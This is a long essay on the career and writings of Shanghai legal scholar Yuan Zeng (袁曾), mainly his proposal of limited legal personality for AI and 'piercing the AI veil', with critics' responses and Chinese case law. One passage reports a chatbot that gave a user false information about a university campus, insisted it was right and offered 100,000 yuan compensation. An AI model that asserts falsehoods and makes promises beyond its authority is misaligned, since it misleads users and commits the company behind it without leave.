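# Yuan Zeng (袁曾), legal scholar of artificial intelligence at Shanghai University: career and work

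## Education, posts and research projects

Yuan Zeng (袁曾, born 1988) is a Chinese legal scholar of artificial intelligence at Shanghai University's law school. He trained in law and first listed his fields as civil, commercial and maritime law. In 2017 the Shanghai journal *Oriental Law* (东方法学) published his article on limited legal personality for AI, the idea that an AI system might count as a legal person in a restricted form. He has since written on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) and on AI in education.

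Most readers will probably come across Yuan's name through the debate over legal personality for AI, which is still going on among lawyers. Chesterman (2026), a law professor at the National University of Singapore, holds that existing legal frameworks can deal with short-term gaps in accountability, though superintelligence might one day force us to rethink law itself. Yuan wanted a change much sooner, to settle more ordinary questions such as who pays when an AI system does damage and who owns what it makes.

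Public information about his career comes mainly from author notes, the short statements of post, field and funding that Chinese journals print with an article. Most of it is in two notes, from January 2020 and January 2024, both in Shanghai University's own social science journal. English-language searches are unreliable because Yuan is his surname, but "Yuan Zeng" in Western order could equally be someone surnamed Zeng. The characters 袁曾 help identify him, and the two notes give the same birth year and the same part of Hubei province, so they almost certainly describe one person.

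Legal personality is the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law. Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor, in *A conceptual framework for legal personality and its application to AI*, treat it as a category of legal doctrine that holds together bundles of rights and duties. One legal person's bundle can be smaller than another's. A company, for example, can own property, sign contracts and answer lawsuits in its own name, but it cannot marry or vote. Chinese civil law recognises natural persons (human beings), legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations. It made no provision for AI when Yang and Zhang reviewed it in 2018 in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格* ("On the fictional legal personality of AI").

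Capacity for liability is the ability to bear legal responsibility for one's own acts, and someone can have legal personality without it. A small child, for example, can inherit a house but cannot be convicted of theft. In Chinese criminal law, this capacity depends on whether someone can recognise what they are doing and control it. *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The development of generative AI and the emergence of capacity for criminal responsibility"), an article on ChatGPT and criminal law, equates these two abilities with independent consciousness and will, and argues that the lack of a human brain does not by itself rule them out in a machine. In civil cases, the obstacle is often that a defendant who owns nothing cannot pay compensation. In *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* ("On copyright protection for works created by intelligent robots"), Shi proposes compulsory insurance if legislators ever make robots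 legal persons. The insurance would pay out before any profits the robot had earned were used.

### From maritime law to digital law

The first of the two author notes is in Yuan (2020), *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* ("Revisiting the legal personality of AI from the functional perspective"). By then he had a doctorate in law and was a postdoctoral researcher at the KoGuan law school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. He also worked part-time as a researcher for Sun Yat-sen University's law school and the Southern Marine Science and Engineering Guangdong Laboratory in Zhuhai. The note has a slash between these two institutions, so it is unclear whether he held one joint appointment or two separate ones.

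Zeng's connection to a marine science laboratory is less surprising given that the note lists his main fields as civil and commercial law and maritime law. The address printed under the article's title is Sun Yat-sen University, where he was part-time, and Shanghai Jiao Tong appears only in the note.

The journal received the manuscript on 11 October 2018 and published it on 15 January 2020, but the funding line includes a grant from 2019. Someone must have revised the note after submission, so it is safer to read it as describing Yuan in 2019 than in 2018.

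Four years later the same journal published Yuan's *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应* ("The legal response to the governance of generative AI") (Yuan, 2024). The article went online on 15 November 2023 and appeared in the January 2024 issue. Yuan was now an associate research fellow (副研究员) at Shanghai University's law school, a research rank equivalent to associate professor. He still had a part-time post at the Zhuhai laboratory and had taken another at the Qianhai research base of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, China's highest prosecution office. Qianhai is a development zone in Shenzhen.

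| | Note of January 2020 | Note of January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main post | Postdoctoral researcher, KoGuan law school, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Associate research fellow, law school, Shanghai University |
| Part-time work | Sun Yat-sen University law school; marine laboratory, Zhuhai | Supreme People's Procuratorate research base, Qianhai; marine laboratory, Zhuhai |
| Declared fields | Civil and commercial law; maritime law | Digital law; international law |
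| Address under the title | Sun Yat-sen University law school | Shanghai University law school |
| Doctorate | Doctor of law | No mention |

The clearest change between the two notes is Zeng's move from a postdoctoral job to a ranked post. The later note omits Sun Yat-sen University and adds the prosecutors' research base, and the marine laboratory is the only institution in both. The later note also leaves out the doctorate, but this means little, since readers would easily assume that someone with a rank at a university law school has one.

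Zeng's declared fields changed completely, at least in name, but some of the change looks like a new label for work he was already doing. The 2020 article was already about AI, as was his 2017 article in *Oriental Law*. Personality, liability for harm and ownership are standard topics in civil law, so a civil lawyer could write about AI in 2017 without claiming a new specialism. Maritime law has also always had a large international side.

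The label was also new. Digital law (数字法学) is the Chinese academic field that studies the law of data, algorithms, platforms and AI. In their survey of the field, *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, Song and Zhao (2024) date its founding and first expansion to 2018–2023, almost exactly the period between the submission of Yuan's first article and the publication of his second. In their account, researchers began with "smart courts" and the use of technology in judging. They then turned to privacy, platforms and algorithms while China was drafting its Personal Information Protection Law and compiling its Civil Code, and a third stage opened in 2019. Digital law was therefore a much less established field for a scholar to name in an author note in 2019 than in 2023.

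In *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學* ("How academic law journals should respond to digital law"), Sun (2026) judges that digital law has become one of the fastest-growing legal disciplines in China. Song and Zhao report the criticism that the field produces "academic bubbles" because it neglects basic legal theory, and Sun mentions critics who find it anti-intellectual and too concerned with imagined problems. Neither work directs these criticisms at Yuan, but they bear on how much to read into the new label, which placed him in a field that was fashionable as well as relevant.

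### Grants

Between them the two notes name five sources of funding. With the 2020 article came:

- a major project of the National Social Science Fund, number 18ZDA145
- the 2019 frontier interdisciplinary fund of the KoGuan law school, number WF118119003/001/042
- the China Postdoctoral Science Foundation, with no number

With the 2024 article came:

- Shanghai's training programme for specialists in education law, number 2023JYFXR068
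- Shanghai University's special fund for teaching reform and research, part of its 2023 programme for building a high-level local university, number N50-2023P0008

An index entry for the 2024 article confirms both later grants, but it joins their numbers into a single string, so a search for either number can fail.

A funding line in a Chinese journal shows that a project supported an article, not that the author led the project, and neither note identifies the leaders of these five. This matters most for 18ZDA145, by far the most prestigious of them, because its number places it in a series whose other entries have named leaders. Peking University Law School's list of its national and ministry grants, *2019年国家社科基金、司法部项目立项*, includes 18ZDA147, two numbers later, as a major project led by Ye Jingyi on the social integration of disabled people, with a research report due in December 2023. Shanghai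 Normal University (2020) likewise listed each of its new major projects under one "chief expert", in a year when the fund approved 338 such projects nationwide.

18ZDA145 therefore presumably had a chief expert too. Yuan was probably not that expert, because these multi-year projects normally go to established professors and he was a postdoctoral researcher. More likely, he belonged to the team or wrote an article that fell within the project's subject. This note is not enough evidence to credit him with a National Social Science Fund major project.

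Zeng is more likely to have won the postdoctoral grant himself, because the China Postdoctoral Science Foundation generally funds individual researchers, but the note gives no project title or number to check this against. The education law programme may also have chosen him personally, as talent programmes usually select people, but the note gives only a name and a number. There is even less evidence about the KoGuan fund and the Shanghai University fund. Both look like internal money, and either could have supported one person or a group.

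A national project of Yuan's own would probably be in one of the same fund's smaller grades, which are the more usual way for a younger academic to get national funding in his own name. The Peking University list includes, for example, a "youth project" on the division of local legislative powers and a "general project" on how the Chinese constitution allocates state power, each under a single named scholar. Neither of Yuan's author notes lists such a project, but a note only has to acknowledge the funding for that article, so he could have held a grant of this kind and used it for other work.

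### Missing dates and present role

Neither note gives the university, year or thesis subject of his doctorate. Based on the fields he declared in 2020, a reasonable guess is that his thesis was in civil, commercial or maritime law. Just as little is known about his earlier degrees.

He was still a postdoctoral researcher when he or the journal last revised the 2020 note, in 2019 or at the very start of 2020, and he had his new post at Shanghai University by November 2023. The university's 2023 teaching grant suggests that he was on its staff for at least part of that year. It is unclear whether he joined as an associate research fellow or rose to that rank after arriving.

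The most recent dated record of his employment is the index entry for Yuan (2024), *智能技术变革下教育的系统性风险及其法律规制* ("Systemic risks to education from changes in intelligent technology, and their legal regulation"), published in the sixth issue for 2024 of *政法论丛*, a law journal from Shandong. The entry still lists him at Shanghai University's law school. It doesn't give his rank, so the evidence that he is an associate research fellow is the note of January 2024. Any promotion since then is unconfirmed, as is his role in 2025 and 2026. The article's subject fits the education law grant of 2023, but the entry lists no funding and doesn't otherwise connect the two.

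## The case for limited legal personality for AI, 2017 to 2020

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published an AI development plan that called for clarity about AI's "legal subject" and the related rights, duties and responsibilities. A legal subject is anyone or anything with legal personality, so the plan seemed to raise the question of whether an AI system could be one. Guo Shaofei (2018) read it that way in *“电子人”法律主体论* ("On electronic persons as legal subjects") and proposed a new class of legal subject, the "electronic person". The Chinese wording could also mean only that lawyers had to settle which people or companies are responsible for an AI system.

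Guo could cite some precedents. In 2010 Japan entered Paro, a care robot shaped like a baby seal, in a household register with its inventor as father. In 2016 the American road safety regulator told Google that its self-driving system could count as a "driver" under federal law. In February 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become electronic persons, able to compensate for the damage they cause, and that October Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia.

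These are weak precedents. The American letter was an interpretation of vehicle safety standards, and the European resolution was only a request to explore an option. Shi Guanbin (2019) notes in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On civil subject status for AI") that Sophia's developers had planned its displays of intelligence in advance.

Chinese lawyers gave three main answers to the question. Some treated AI as a tool and denied it legal personality. Zheng Ge, for example, argued in 2017 that legal personality for robots is superfluous because a human always ends up bearing the liability. Others, like Guo, wanted AI to be a legal subject in its own right. Yuan proposed limited legal personality as a compromise. Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("An analysis of the legal personality of intelligent robots"), listed ten positions, though several differ more in name than in substance.

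Guo, Shi and Feng Jie (2019), in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("Jurisprudential reflections on AI as a legal subject"), all cite Yuan and count him as a supporter of legal personality for AI, not as someone proposing a compromise. Their reading is reasonable, because an AI system with very few rights would still be a legal person, just as a company is.

### The 2017 article

Yuan made his proposal in *人工智能有限法律人格审视* ("An examination of limited legal personality for AI"), which appeared in the fifth issue of *Oriental Law* for 2017. The journal publishes six issues a year, so he had probably written most of the article before the State Council's plan came out.

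As Sun Zhanli summarises the argument, AI should have legal personality because it can act independently, which qualifies it to hold rights and bear duties. That personality is limited because AI can bear the consequences of its acts only to a limited extent. It therefore needs special rules, including its own arrangements for tort (the law of compensation for harm).

Yuan wanted limited personality to be followed by a clear principle for assigning liability, compulsory liability insurance, a regulatory system that puts people first, and faster work on an "AI Development Law". The aim was to let AI develop within bounds that people could control. The programme is fairly cautious, and much of it doesn't depend on legal personality. Legislators can require insurance for a machine that is only property, as they already do for cars.

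One of Yuan's sources was Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer. Sun cites Yuan's article for Hallevy's view that AI has no soul and can have only a limited personality, but that criminal law can treat it much as it treats a company. The comparison with companies became more important in Yuan's later work, and his critics have focused their criticism on it.

The first step of the 2017 argument looks weaker than the second. A guard dog also acts without waiting for instructions, and nobody thinks this qualifies it to own property. Yuan needed to explain why a machine's independence should count for more than a dog's, or give a different reason for granting machines legal personality.

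In late 2019, Shi listed five works that support a limited personality for AI, of which Yuan's article was the earliest. Shi's bibliography gives Yuan's name as 袁增 instead of 袁曾, so a search for citations by author could easily miss this citation.

### Personality as a legal device

The argument of Yuan's 2020 article runs as follows:

1. The large-scale use of AI already raises practical legal problems: who is liable for harm, what rights an AI system can have, and who owns the intellectual property in what it makes.
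2. To solve them, lawyers must decide whether AI has legal personality and, if so, what kind.
3. Neither a complete denial nor a complete affirmation meets practical needs.
4. The gradual extension of legal personality, and the way companies became legal persons, show that the law recognises personality as a functional arrangement to meet practical needs.
5. The law should therefore recognise a limited personality for AI and make "piercing the AI veil" (穿透人工智能面纱) the first principle for assigning liability.

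The main change since 2017 is the reason for granting personality. In the earlier article, AI qualified through its own capacity to act. In the later argument, the law can grant AI personality because doing so is useful, without first establishing whether a machine has a mind. The guard dog is also no longer a problem for the argument, since the law has no practical need to make it a legal person.

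The history supports part of this. Feng, who rejects personality for robots, agrees that even a "natural person" is a legal construction, a convenient grouping of the rights and duties that attach to one human being. Feng also gives practical reasons for treating a company as a person. Doing so keeps the company's assets separate from its investors' property, so that the company's creditors have first claim on those assets. It also stops investors, or their private creditors, from pulling money out when the company gets into trouble, and usually limits an investor's loss to the sum invested.

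So lawmakers can create legal persons when they find it useful, but the history of companies doesn't show whether an AI system would be a useful one. Supporters of robot personality also cite the slaves and women whom the law once excluded. This comparison fits Yuan's argument poorly, because the law had wronged those people by excluding them, whereas it gave companies personality for other people's convenience.

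The idea of a veil comes from company law. Normally a company pays its own debts and its shareholders do not. In exceptional cases, such as when shareholders have used the company to dodge their obligations, a court can "pierce the corporate veil" and make them pay. Yuan applies this exception to AI by default, so that when AI causes harm, courts would first look for the people behind it.

Readers who rely on the journal's English abstract will miss this, because a doctrine that can "unveil the mysteries of AI liability" sounds like one that clears up confusion. The abstract also mistranslates the historical step. It translates the Chinese phrase for the formation of fictional legal persons, such as companies, as "the proposed AI legal personality".

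### A driverless car injures a pedestrian

An invented example makes the difference between the three positions easier to see. A driverless car injures a pedestrian, whose losses come to 1 million yuan. The car is insured for 600,000 yuan and, if the law allows it to own money, has another 100,000 yuan saved from fares.

| Position | Who is liable | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | The manufacturer, owner or user, under ordinary law | Insurer: 600,000. Whoever is liable: 400,000 |
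| Full personality | The car | Insurer: 600,000. The car: 100,000. Nobody: 300,000 |
| Yuan's rule | The people or companies behind the car | Insurer: 600,000. Those people or companies: 400,000 |

If the law denies AI legal personality, the pedestrian has to find a human being or company that is liable under the ordinary rules. Chinese law at the time made manufacturers liable for harm from defective products. Shi describes one proposal for cars that sometimes hand control back to a driver. The driver would be liable if he or she ignored an alert to take over, and the manufacturer would be liable if the car gave no alert. Other scholars feared that product liability would discourage manufacturers or leave some victims without compensation.

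Full personality, at least in its simplest form, leaves the pedestrian 300,000 yuan short. Its supporters noticed the problem. *自动驾驶汽车侵权责任问题研究* ("A study on the tort liability for self-driving vehicles") (2019) proposes an independent personality for the car, but with people and companies still sharing the cost. Insurance would pay first and the car's own property next. The car could then recover money from its designer, manufacturer, seller or user. For cars in public use, the whole industry would pay through a common fund.

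Under Yuan's rule the pedestrian can claim directly from the people behind the car, although the law might require the car's 100,000 yuan to be used first. Much the same people end up paying as if the car were denied legal personality. But the veil metaphor doesn't settle how to divide the bill between manufacturer, owner and user, which is what they would argue about in court. Yuan seems to have addressed this question in *无人驾驶汽车侵权责任的链式分配机制* ("A chain mechanism for allocating tort liability for driverless cars"), which appeared under his name in *Oriental Law* in 2019. Judging by the title, he would spread liability along the chain of people involved.

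### Companies, animals and robots

Feng makes the most developed case against comparing AI with companies. Feng argues that a legal subject must meet two conditions. The factual condition is that it has a will, meaning it can understand its rights and duties and choose or adjust its conduct accordingly. The normative condition is that there are good policy reasons for the law to give it rights and duties.

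A company meets the factual condition because human beings act for it. When a director signs a contract, the law attributes the signature to the company. The company's rights and duties are ultimately those of its members. A robot is different because people make it but are not part of it, so it contains no human will that the law could attribute to it.

Feng therefore compares robots with animals. A chimpanzee that gets hit for taking another's banana learns that taking it leads to pain, but not that taking it is wrong. Feng thinks the same is true of a robot, because its algorithm connects actions with permission or punishment but contains no concept of "ought". A robot may find regularities in thousands of court judgments without understanding why similar cases should have similar outcomes.

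This bears more heavily on Yuan's 2017 article than on his 2020 one. If personality is only a useful device, it is not obvious why its holder needs to understand duty. Shi makes the related point that the law treats people who lack all capacity for legal acts as legal subjects, and that a newborn baby has no more grasp of "ought" than the chimpanzee. Feng could reply that parents act for a baby much as directors act for a company, but the law could appoint someone to act for a robot too. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* ("Rethinking the establishment of AI as a legal subject"), a 2024 article, proposes this, with AI as a person of limited capacity under a guardian. It also finds the limited view logically inconsistent.

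Feng objects to the halfway status on the grounds that something either is a legal subject or isn't, however many rights it has. Yuan can accept this and still defend the status by saying that AI is a legal subject with few rights. Sun Zhanli reports a similar complaint about the word "limited" from Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei, who thought it suggested a cut-down human being. They preferred a separate, "secondary" personality for AI, with a register modelled on the one for companies. Yang and Zhang later called this personality "fictional" but kept the register.

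The policy argument is harder to answer. Feng imagines a pet owner who sets aside a small sum as the pet's "own" property and tells a passer-by it bites to claim against that money. Robot personality could help owners avoid liability in the same way. Yuan's veil rule prevents this by letting the injured person claim the owner's money. But the owner then pays just as if the robot were property, so Zheng Ge's complaint that the robot's personality is superfluous applies again.

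### What limited personality adds

Feng considers three ways of paying for harm by robots and finds that none requires the robot to have legal personality. If the owner, manufacturer or user pays, the robot is their tool. If they set up a compensation fund, the fund can be a legal person without the robot being one. Compulsory insurance already works for cars, which are not legal persons either. Feng allows one possible exception, for a robot that could itself profit from its work.

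In *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎* ("The asset basis for sharing liability in accidents involving automated vehicles"), Feng Jue (2020) considers legal personality in terms of the money available to pay victims. Some scholars had suggested that manufacturers, developers and drivers put up capital for a smart car, which would then have an "instrumental" personality and its own assets. Feng Jue opposes this and thinks the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to make a machine a legal person because it would be useful. That standard seems right to me for judging Yuan's 2020 article, which argues from usefulness.

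The best argument for Yuan's position concerns accidents in which nobody did anything wrong. In *人工智能机器人的法律责任* ("The legal liability of AI robots"), published in Chinese translation, the American lawyer John Frank Weaver (2019) considers an AI system that causes harm although its supervisor was careful, no one else caused the accident and the product had no defect. The victim then has nobody to sue under fault or product liability. Weaver would make the AI system itself liable and have it pay from insurance or a reserve fund.

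Yuan could use limited personality for the same purpose. The law would treat the harm as the machine's own wrong but make the people behind it pay, and the victim would not have to prove which of them had made a mistake. This goes a little beyond what he wrote, but it gives both halves of his proposal a purpose. However, legislators could get the same result by making manufacturers or owners strictly liable (liable without fault), which is a much more familiar approach.

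Yuan can also point out that liability is only one of the problems he lists. Piercing the veil determines who pays for harm, but not who owns a poem that a machine has written or whether a machine can make a contract. With limited personality, a single legal entity could hold the machine's property, contracts and insurance.

Shi shows how this might work. The owner would hold the robot's earnings on its behalf and could spend them, while insurance bought before the robot left the factory would serve as its starting assets. After a payout, the owner could renew its cover. Insurers would in effect decide which robots were safe enough to use, since a robot they refused to insure again would have to stop taking part in civil transactions. An owner who let it continue would share liability for everything it did.

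After designing all this, Shi concludes that China doesn't urgently need it. Copyright law can treat a machine's output as the work of the person using it, and product liability or special insurance can deal with driverless cars. Shi mistakenly thought that no scholar had proposed personality as the answer to driverless-car accidents. The Shanghai University journal had published such a proposal that January. Shi's conclusion still holds up well, and it goes against Yuan's claim that lawyers must settle the question of personality before they can solve the practical problems.

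In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI law research"), Liu Yanhong (2019) argued, like other critics, that the field was inventing its problems, and accused scholars of attaching "AI" to legal concepts almost at random. The charge of inventing problems is only partly fair to Yuan's work, since his 2020 article began with accidents and disputes over ownership, which are real problems. It is less clear that they concern legal personality.

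Chinese courts have not adopted his answer. According to 浙江法治报's *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿* (2026), a user asked a chatbot about a university in June 2025 and got false information about one of its campuses. The chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The user sued the company behind it for 9,999 yuan. The court held that AI is not a civil subject and cannot make a legally meaningful promise, and that the chatbot's offer did not count as the company's promise either.

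If the law had given the chatbot limited personality, including the power to make promises, the user could have argued that the company behind it had to honour this one. Few companies would welcome that. Legislators could prevent it by withholding the power to make contracts, but the more powers they withheld, the less reason there would be to call the chatbot a legal person.

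## Digital currency, generative AI and education, from 2021

By the end of 2021 Yuan was writing about the power of technology companies as well as the status of machines. Facebook had renamed itself Meta that October and made the "metaverse", a network of shared virtual worlds, its main focus. On 10 December, the Shanghai University journal received Yuan's manuscript about what people should use for money there. Yuan (2022), *A Chinese Approach to Currency Governance in the "Metaverse"*, was published the following March and proposed the digital yuan, the electronic form of China's currency.

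Yuan argued that people need a way to move value in and out of virtual worlds, because what they do there has real effects outside. Platform companies already issued digital tokens that could be used to price goods and settle payments. Yuan thought such tokens would always have an unstable value and a limited reach, and would escape regulation, because no state backed them. He also blamed their "decentralised" issuers, which is odd because companies issue these tokens. He may have meant only that there were many issuers.

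The proposal is difficult to extend to foreign users, because players in Brazil or Germany, for example, would have to hold money from China's central bank. Yuan wanted to begin with soft law on supervision and data protection, in the form of standards that countries agree on without a binding treaty. This gives foreign governments a way to discuss the idea but little reason to accept it. He also wanted tighter limits on the power of platform companies, and hoped China would seize the "commanding heights" of the metaverse economy. He returned to both themes in his work on AI.

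Yuan reportedly published a second article on the subject that year, *元宇宙空间铸币权论* ("On the right to issue money in the metaverse"), in *Oriental Law*, but this is unconfirmed. The first article gives Shanghai University's law school as his address, so he had moved to Shanghai by March 2022, about twenty months before his article on generative AI went online.

### Capacity for liability

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Yuan reportedly responded within months with *生成式人工智能的责任能力研究* ("A study of generative AI's capacity for liability"), published in the third issue of *Oriental Law* for 2023. The title is neutral, and it is unconfirmed whether he thought generative AI had this capacity, what test he used or who he thought should pay for harm.

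Other lawyers were divided over systems like ChatGPT. In May 2023, Fu Shuju's *生成式人工智能视域下的人权* ("Human rights in the context of generative AI") listed limited personality as one of the three main views. The compromise Yuan had proposed in 2017 therefore remained a recognised position, whether or not he still held it.

The boldest case for capacity came from criminal law. In an article on ChatGPT and criminal responsibility, Liu Xianquan (2024) still classes ChatGPT as "weak" AI. But Liu thinks that it may, like a human being, be subject to both natural laws, which act on it from outside, and moral laws, which a free being gives itself. If both apply, it may have free will, which Liu treats as the most essential condition for criminal responsibility. Liu also thinks it doesn't matter that present punishments don't fit a machine.

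The word "may" is important here, because Liu gives only a reason not to rule out free will in a machine. A court would need more than that to convict one.

### Algorithms and the companies behind them

Yuan's position is easier to establish in his January 2024 article on governing generative AI. He thought its large-scale use had already created problems in intellectual property, crime and the use of data that existing law could not address. One of his keywords is "cyber violence", the usual Chinese term for online abuse, so he was probably also concerned about harassment.

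Yuan mainly criticizes the prevailing approach to AI governance for concentrating on algorithms and neglecting the overall duties of whoever is responsible for them. He argues that, as a result, legal theory cannot keep up with the technology and does little to help with practical problems.

The complaint makes sense given the rules of the time. In March 2022 China began to regulate recommendation algorithms, and many companies had to file details of theirs with the internet regulator. Rules on synthetic text, images and video followed in January 2023. In July 2023 regulators enacted the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, as Zou and Zhang describe in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*.

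If a chatbot falsely tells people that a doctor has lost her licence, a regulator who thinks mainly about algorithms will ask whether the company filed the right papers, tested the model and cleaned its training data. The doctor will want to know who must deal with her complaint, who must stop the chatbot repeating the claim and who will compensate her, especially if one company trained the model and another put it in an app.

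Still, Yuan's complaint is a little harsh on the regulators. The Interim Measures make the provider responsible as a producer of online content and, where the service involves personal information, as a handler of that information. This places a duty on a company rather than setting a rule about an algorithm. The Measures do leave compensation to other laws. Yuan's article went online only four months after the Measures, so he may have written much of it before they were final.

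He also worries, more broadly, that private technology capital is coming to hold the real power in digital space. This gives him a reason to care about companies' duties even where nobody has suffered an injury that a court could compensate. A company that runs a popular model decides what the model will answer and who can use it, usually long before any regulator takes an interest.

As the abstract describes it, his remedy is very general. He calls for a complete framework built on "structured" and systematic thinking, with research on legal rules keeping ahead of events. The 2017 programme was easier to argue with because it included specific proposals, compulsory insurance and a statute.

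### Whether limited personality survives

The abstract of the 2024 article doesn't mention legal personality, and its wording could be read as supporting or opposing it. Yuan calls generative AI a "production tool", which sounds like the language of those who deny it any legal personality. But he also credits it with human-like abilities to reason and act, and in 2017 he argued that AI should be a legal person because it could act independently.

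The journal translates 行为能力 as "behavioral ability", but the phrase is also the civil law term for the capacity to perform legal acts, such as signing a contract. A civil lawyer would surely notice the double meaning, but Zeng may not have intended it. The word "human-like" suggests that he was describing what the software can do.

His emphasis on the duties of those responsible fits both with treating AI as property and with piercing the AI veil, his earlier rule that liability should pass through the machine to the people behind it. It therefore doesn't show whether he kept limited personality, narrowed it or dropped it. But he could now summarise his case for reform without limited personality, whereas in 2020 he had thought that lawyers must settle the question of personality first.

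Some of his opponents agree with him that AI's legal status must be clear before new AI legislation is made. *生成式人工智能客体属性的挑战与回应* ("Generative AI's status as an object: challenges and responses"), a 2024 article, takes this view but rejects treating AI as a legal subject, even a "limited subject". It argues that an AI system's intelligence does not originate within the system, and that supporters of legal-subject status misunderstand how the law comes to create fictional persons such as companies.

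### Making the provider pay

Yang Xianbin (2024) starts from the same denial and asks what it means for victims, in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* ("The assumption and limitation of indirect tort liability by providers of generative AI services"). Yang is a professor at East China University of Political Science and Law in Shanghai. Liu Xianquan also works there, and their accounts are among the most sharply opposed.

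Yang argues that ChatGPT and similar systems are not civil subjects, and that the service provider must answer for the harm they cause. The provider both produces content and manages a platform, and it has a duty to keep the service safe, which includes reviewing content. If it breaks this duty, it normally has "corresponding supplementary liability", which in Chinese tort law means that it pays after the direct wrongdoer and only as far as its own failing justifies.

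Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write a convincing story about food poisoning at a restaurant and posts it online. The restaurant loses 100,000 yuan, and the user can pay only 40,000. If the provider's checks were careless, it would have to contribute to the remaining 60,000. If a court thought the provider's failing justified only 30,000, the restaurant would still be 30,000 short. But if the provider knew or should have known what the user was doing, it would be jointly liable, and the restaurant could claim the full 100,000 from it, and perhaps punitive damages as well.

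A provider that has paid supplementary damages can usually recover the money from the wrongdoer. Yang would forbid this in some cases where the infringing content resulted from unlawful sources or unlawful input and the user then spread it, because the provider had failed in a double duty of review. The restaurant story might well be such a case. Yang also wants to limit providers' liability through exemptions based on three existing rules: the "safe harbour" for platforms that act promptly on complaints, fair use in copyright, and reasonable use of personal information.

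This supplies much of what Yuan had found missing four months earlier. It sets out a company's duties and the consequences of breaking them, without requiring AI to be a legal person. Yang is also more lenient toward companies than Yuan's veil rule, under which the victim goes directly to the people behind the machine. Yang usually holds the user liable before the provider. That seems fair when the user set out to do harm, but it is hard to apply to the doctor's case, where the chatbot made up the claim and there may be no human wrongdoer to hold liable first.

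In *Scenario-based Classification and Attribution of Tort Liability*, Liang Yuangao agrees that generative AI is not a legal subject and that the provider should be liable, but thinks the basis of liability has to vary with the situation.

The courts have taken a similar line. In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim by the user whom a chatbot had "promised" 100,000 yuan. Neither side appealed, so the judgment is final, according to Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. Liang reads this and other recent rulings as setting out a fault-based framework, in line with the Interim Measures. Under such a framework, a claimant generally has to show that the provider breached a duty, so the outcome depends largely on what the provider's duties are. Yuan had called for more attention to those duties, though the courts may have reached their position independently.

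Fault can be very hard to prove from outside a company. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* ("On tort liability for incorrect personal information generated by AI"), therefore argues that when a company harms someone in its role as a handler of personal information, the law should presume it was at fault and let it try to prove otherwise. In other cases, the victim would have to prove fault. The doctor would be much better off under the presumption, since she cannot find out why the chatbot said what it did.

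### The philosophical case against AI personhood

Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025) think lawyers on both sides have argued too much about what is useful and too little about what a person is. In *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("An ontological analysis of generative AI's qualification as a subject"), they deny that generative AI can be a subject, have dignity or bear responsibility.

They cite both of Yuan's articles on personality. The 2017 article is their source for a scheme in which registration and compulsory insurance would ensure that someone is always liable. They seem to cite the 2020 article for the view that generative AI has an "instrumental" personality, but that citation can't be quite right, since Yuan published the article almost three years before ChatGPT came out.

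Li and colleagues first argue that a subject needs self-awareness and initiative. They say generative AI has no body or inner life and only solves closed problems that people give it. Some of this has dated quickly, since AI agents now plan their own steps and can work on a long task for hours, although a person usually chooses the task. The claim about inner life is harder to test. Li and colleagues also object to the comparison with companies, much as Feng Jie did in 2019.

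The second argument comes from Kant, who distinguished things, which have value only as means, from persons, who are ends in themselves. If a person is by definition something that nobody may treat as a mere tool, then "instrumental personality" is a contradiction, and "limited personality" is close to one.

This argument works against Yuan only if legal personality is the same as personality in Kant's sense. The Chinese word 人格 covers both, which makes them easy to confuse. But a company has legal personality, and nobody thinks its owners violate its dignity when they sell it or wind it up for profit. Li and colleagues reply that people grant a company its legal capacity and can take it away, and that this capacity ultimately rests on respect for human dignity. Yuan could say the same of a limited personality for AI, which legislators would create for people's benefit and could also abolish.

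The first two arguments are also in tension. Li and colleagues write that even a future AI with self-awareness could not have a personality comparable to ours, because it would still be a tool and would have to follow Asimov's three laws, the science fiction writer's rules for keeping robots obedient and harmless. If self-awareness is what makes a subject, it is hard to see why a self-aware machine should not count as one because of the purpose people built it for. Liu Xianquan, who uses a similar distinction between natural and moral law, is at least willing to judge the machine by its abilities.

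Their third argument, about responsibility, is much stronger. Deleting a program would not deter it, as a death sentence is meant to, and would do little to console a victim. Worse, giving a machine legal personality would let people shift the blame to it. Li and colleagues mention a death involving a da Vinci surgical robot, which investigators attributed mainly to the surgeon's mistakes. In such cases, they say, operators tend to blame the device while manufacturers look for technical grounds to escape product liability. They would make the people involved jointly or strictly liable, because a long chain of contributors makes responsibility harder to trace but doesn't remove it.

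Yuan would address the worry about shifting blame by piercing the AI veil. Li and colleagues do not discuss this, though it is the main practical proposal of the 2020 article they cite.

### Risks to education

Yuan's 2024 article on education is about what happens to schools and universities when students can get knowledge without them, and has little to do with liability. The risks he names go well beyond students using a chatbot to do their homework.

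Yuan begins by arguing that AI has levelled the differences in knowledge and accumulated learning between teachers and students, which upsets a system in which students advance by stages. A fourteen-year-old can now ask for an explanation of university-level physics and get one suited to their age. Meanwhile, the gap between well-funded and badly funded education has not narrowed. The two claims are compatible because a chatbot can help students catch up with their teachers even if poor schools remain as far behind rich ones as before.

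"Levelled" is too strong, because a student with a chatbot can often produce the teacher's answer without being able to tell whether it is right. Yuan seems to see this problem, since he proposes that education do more to strengthen people's basic abilities.

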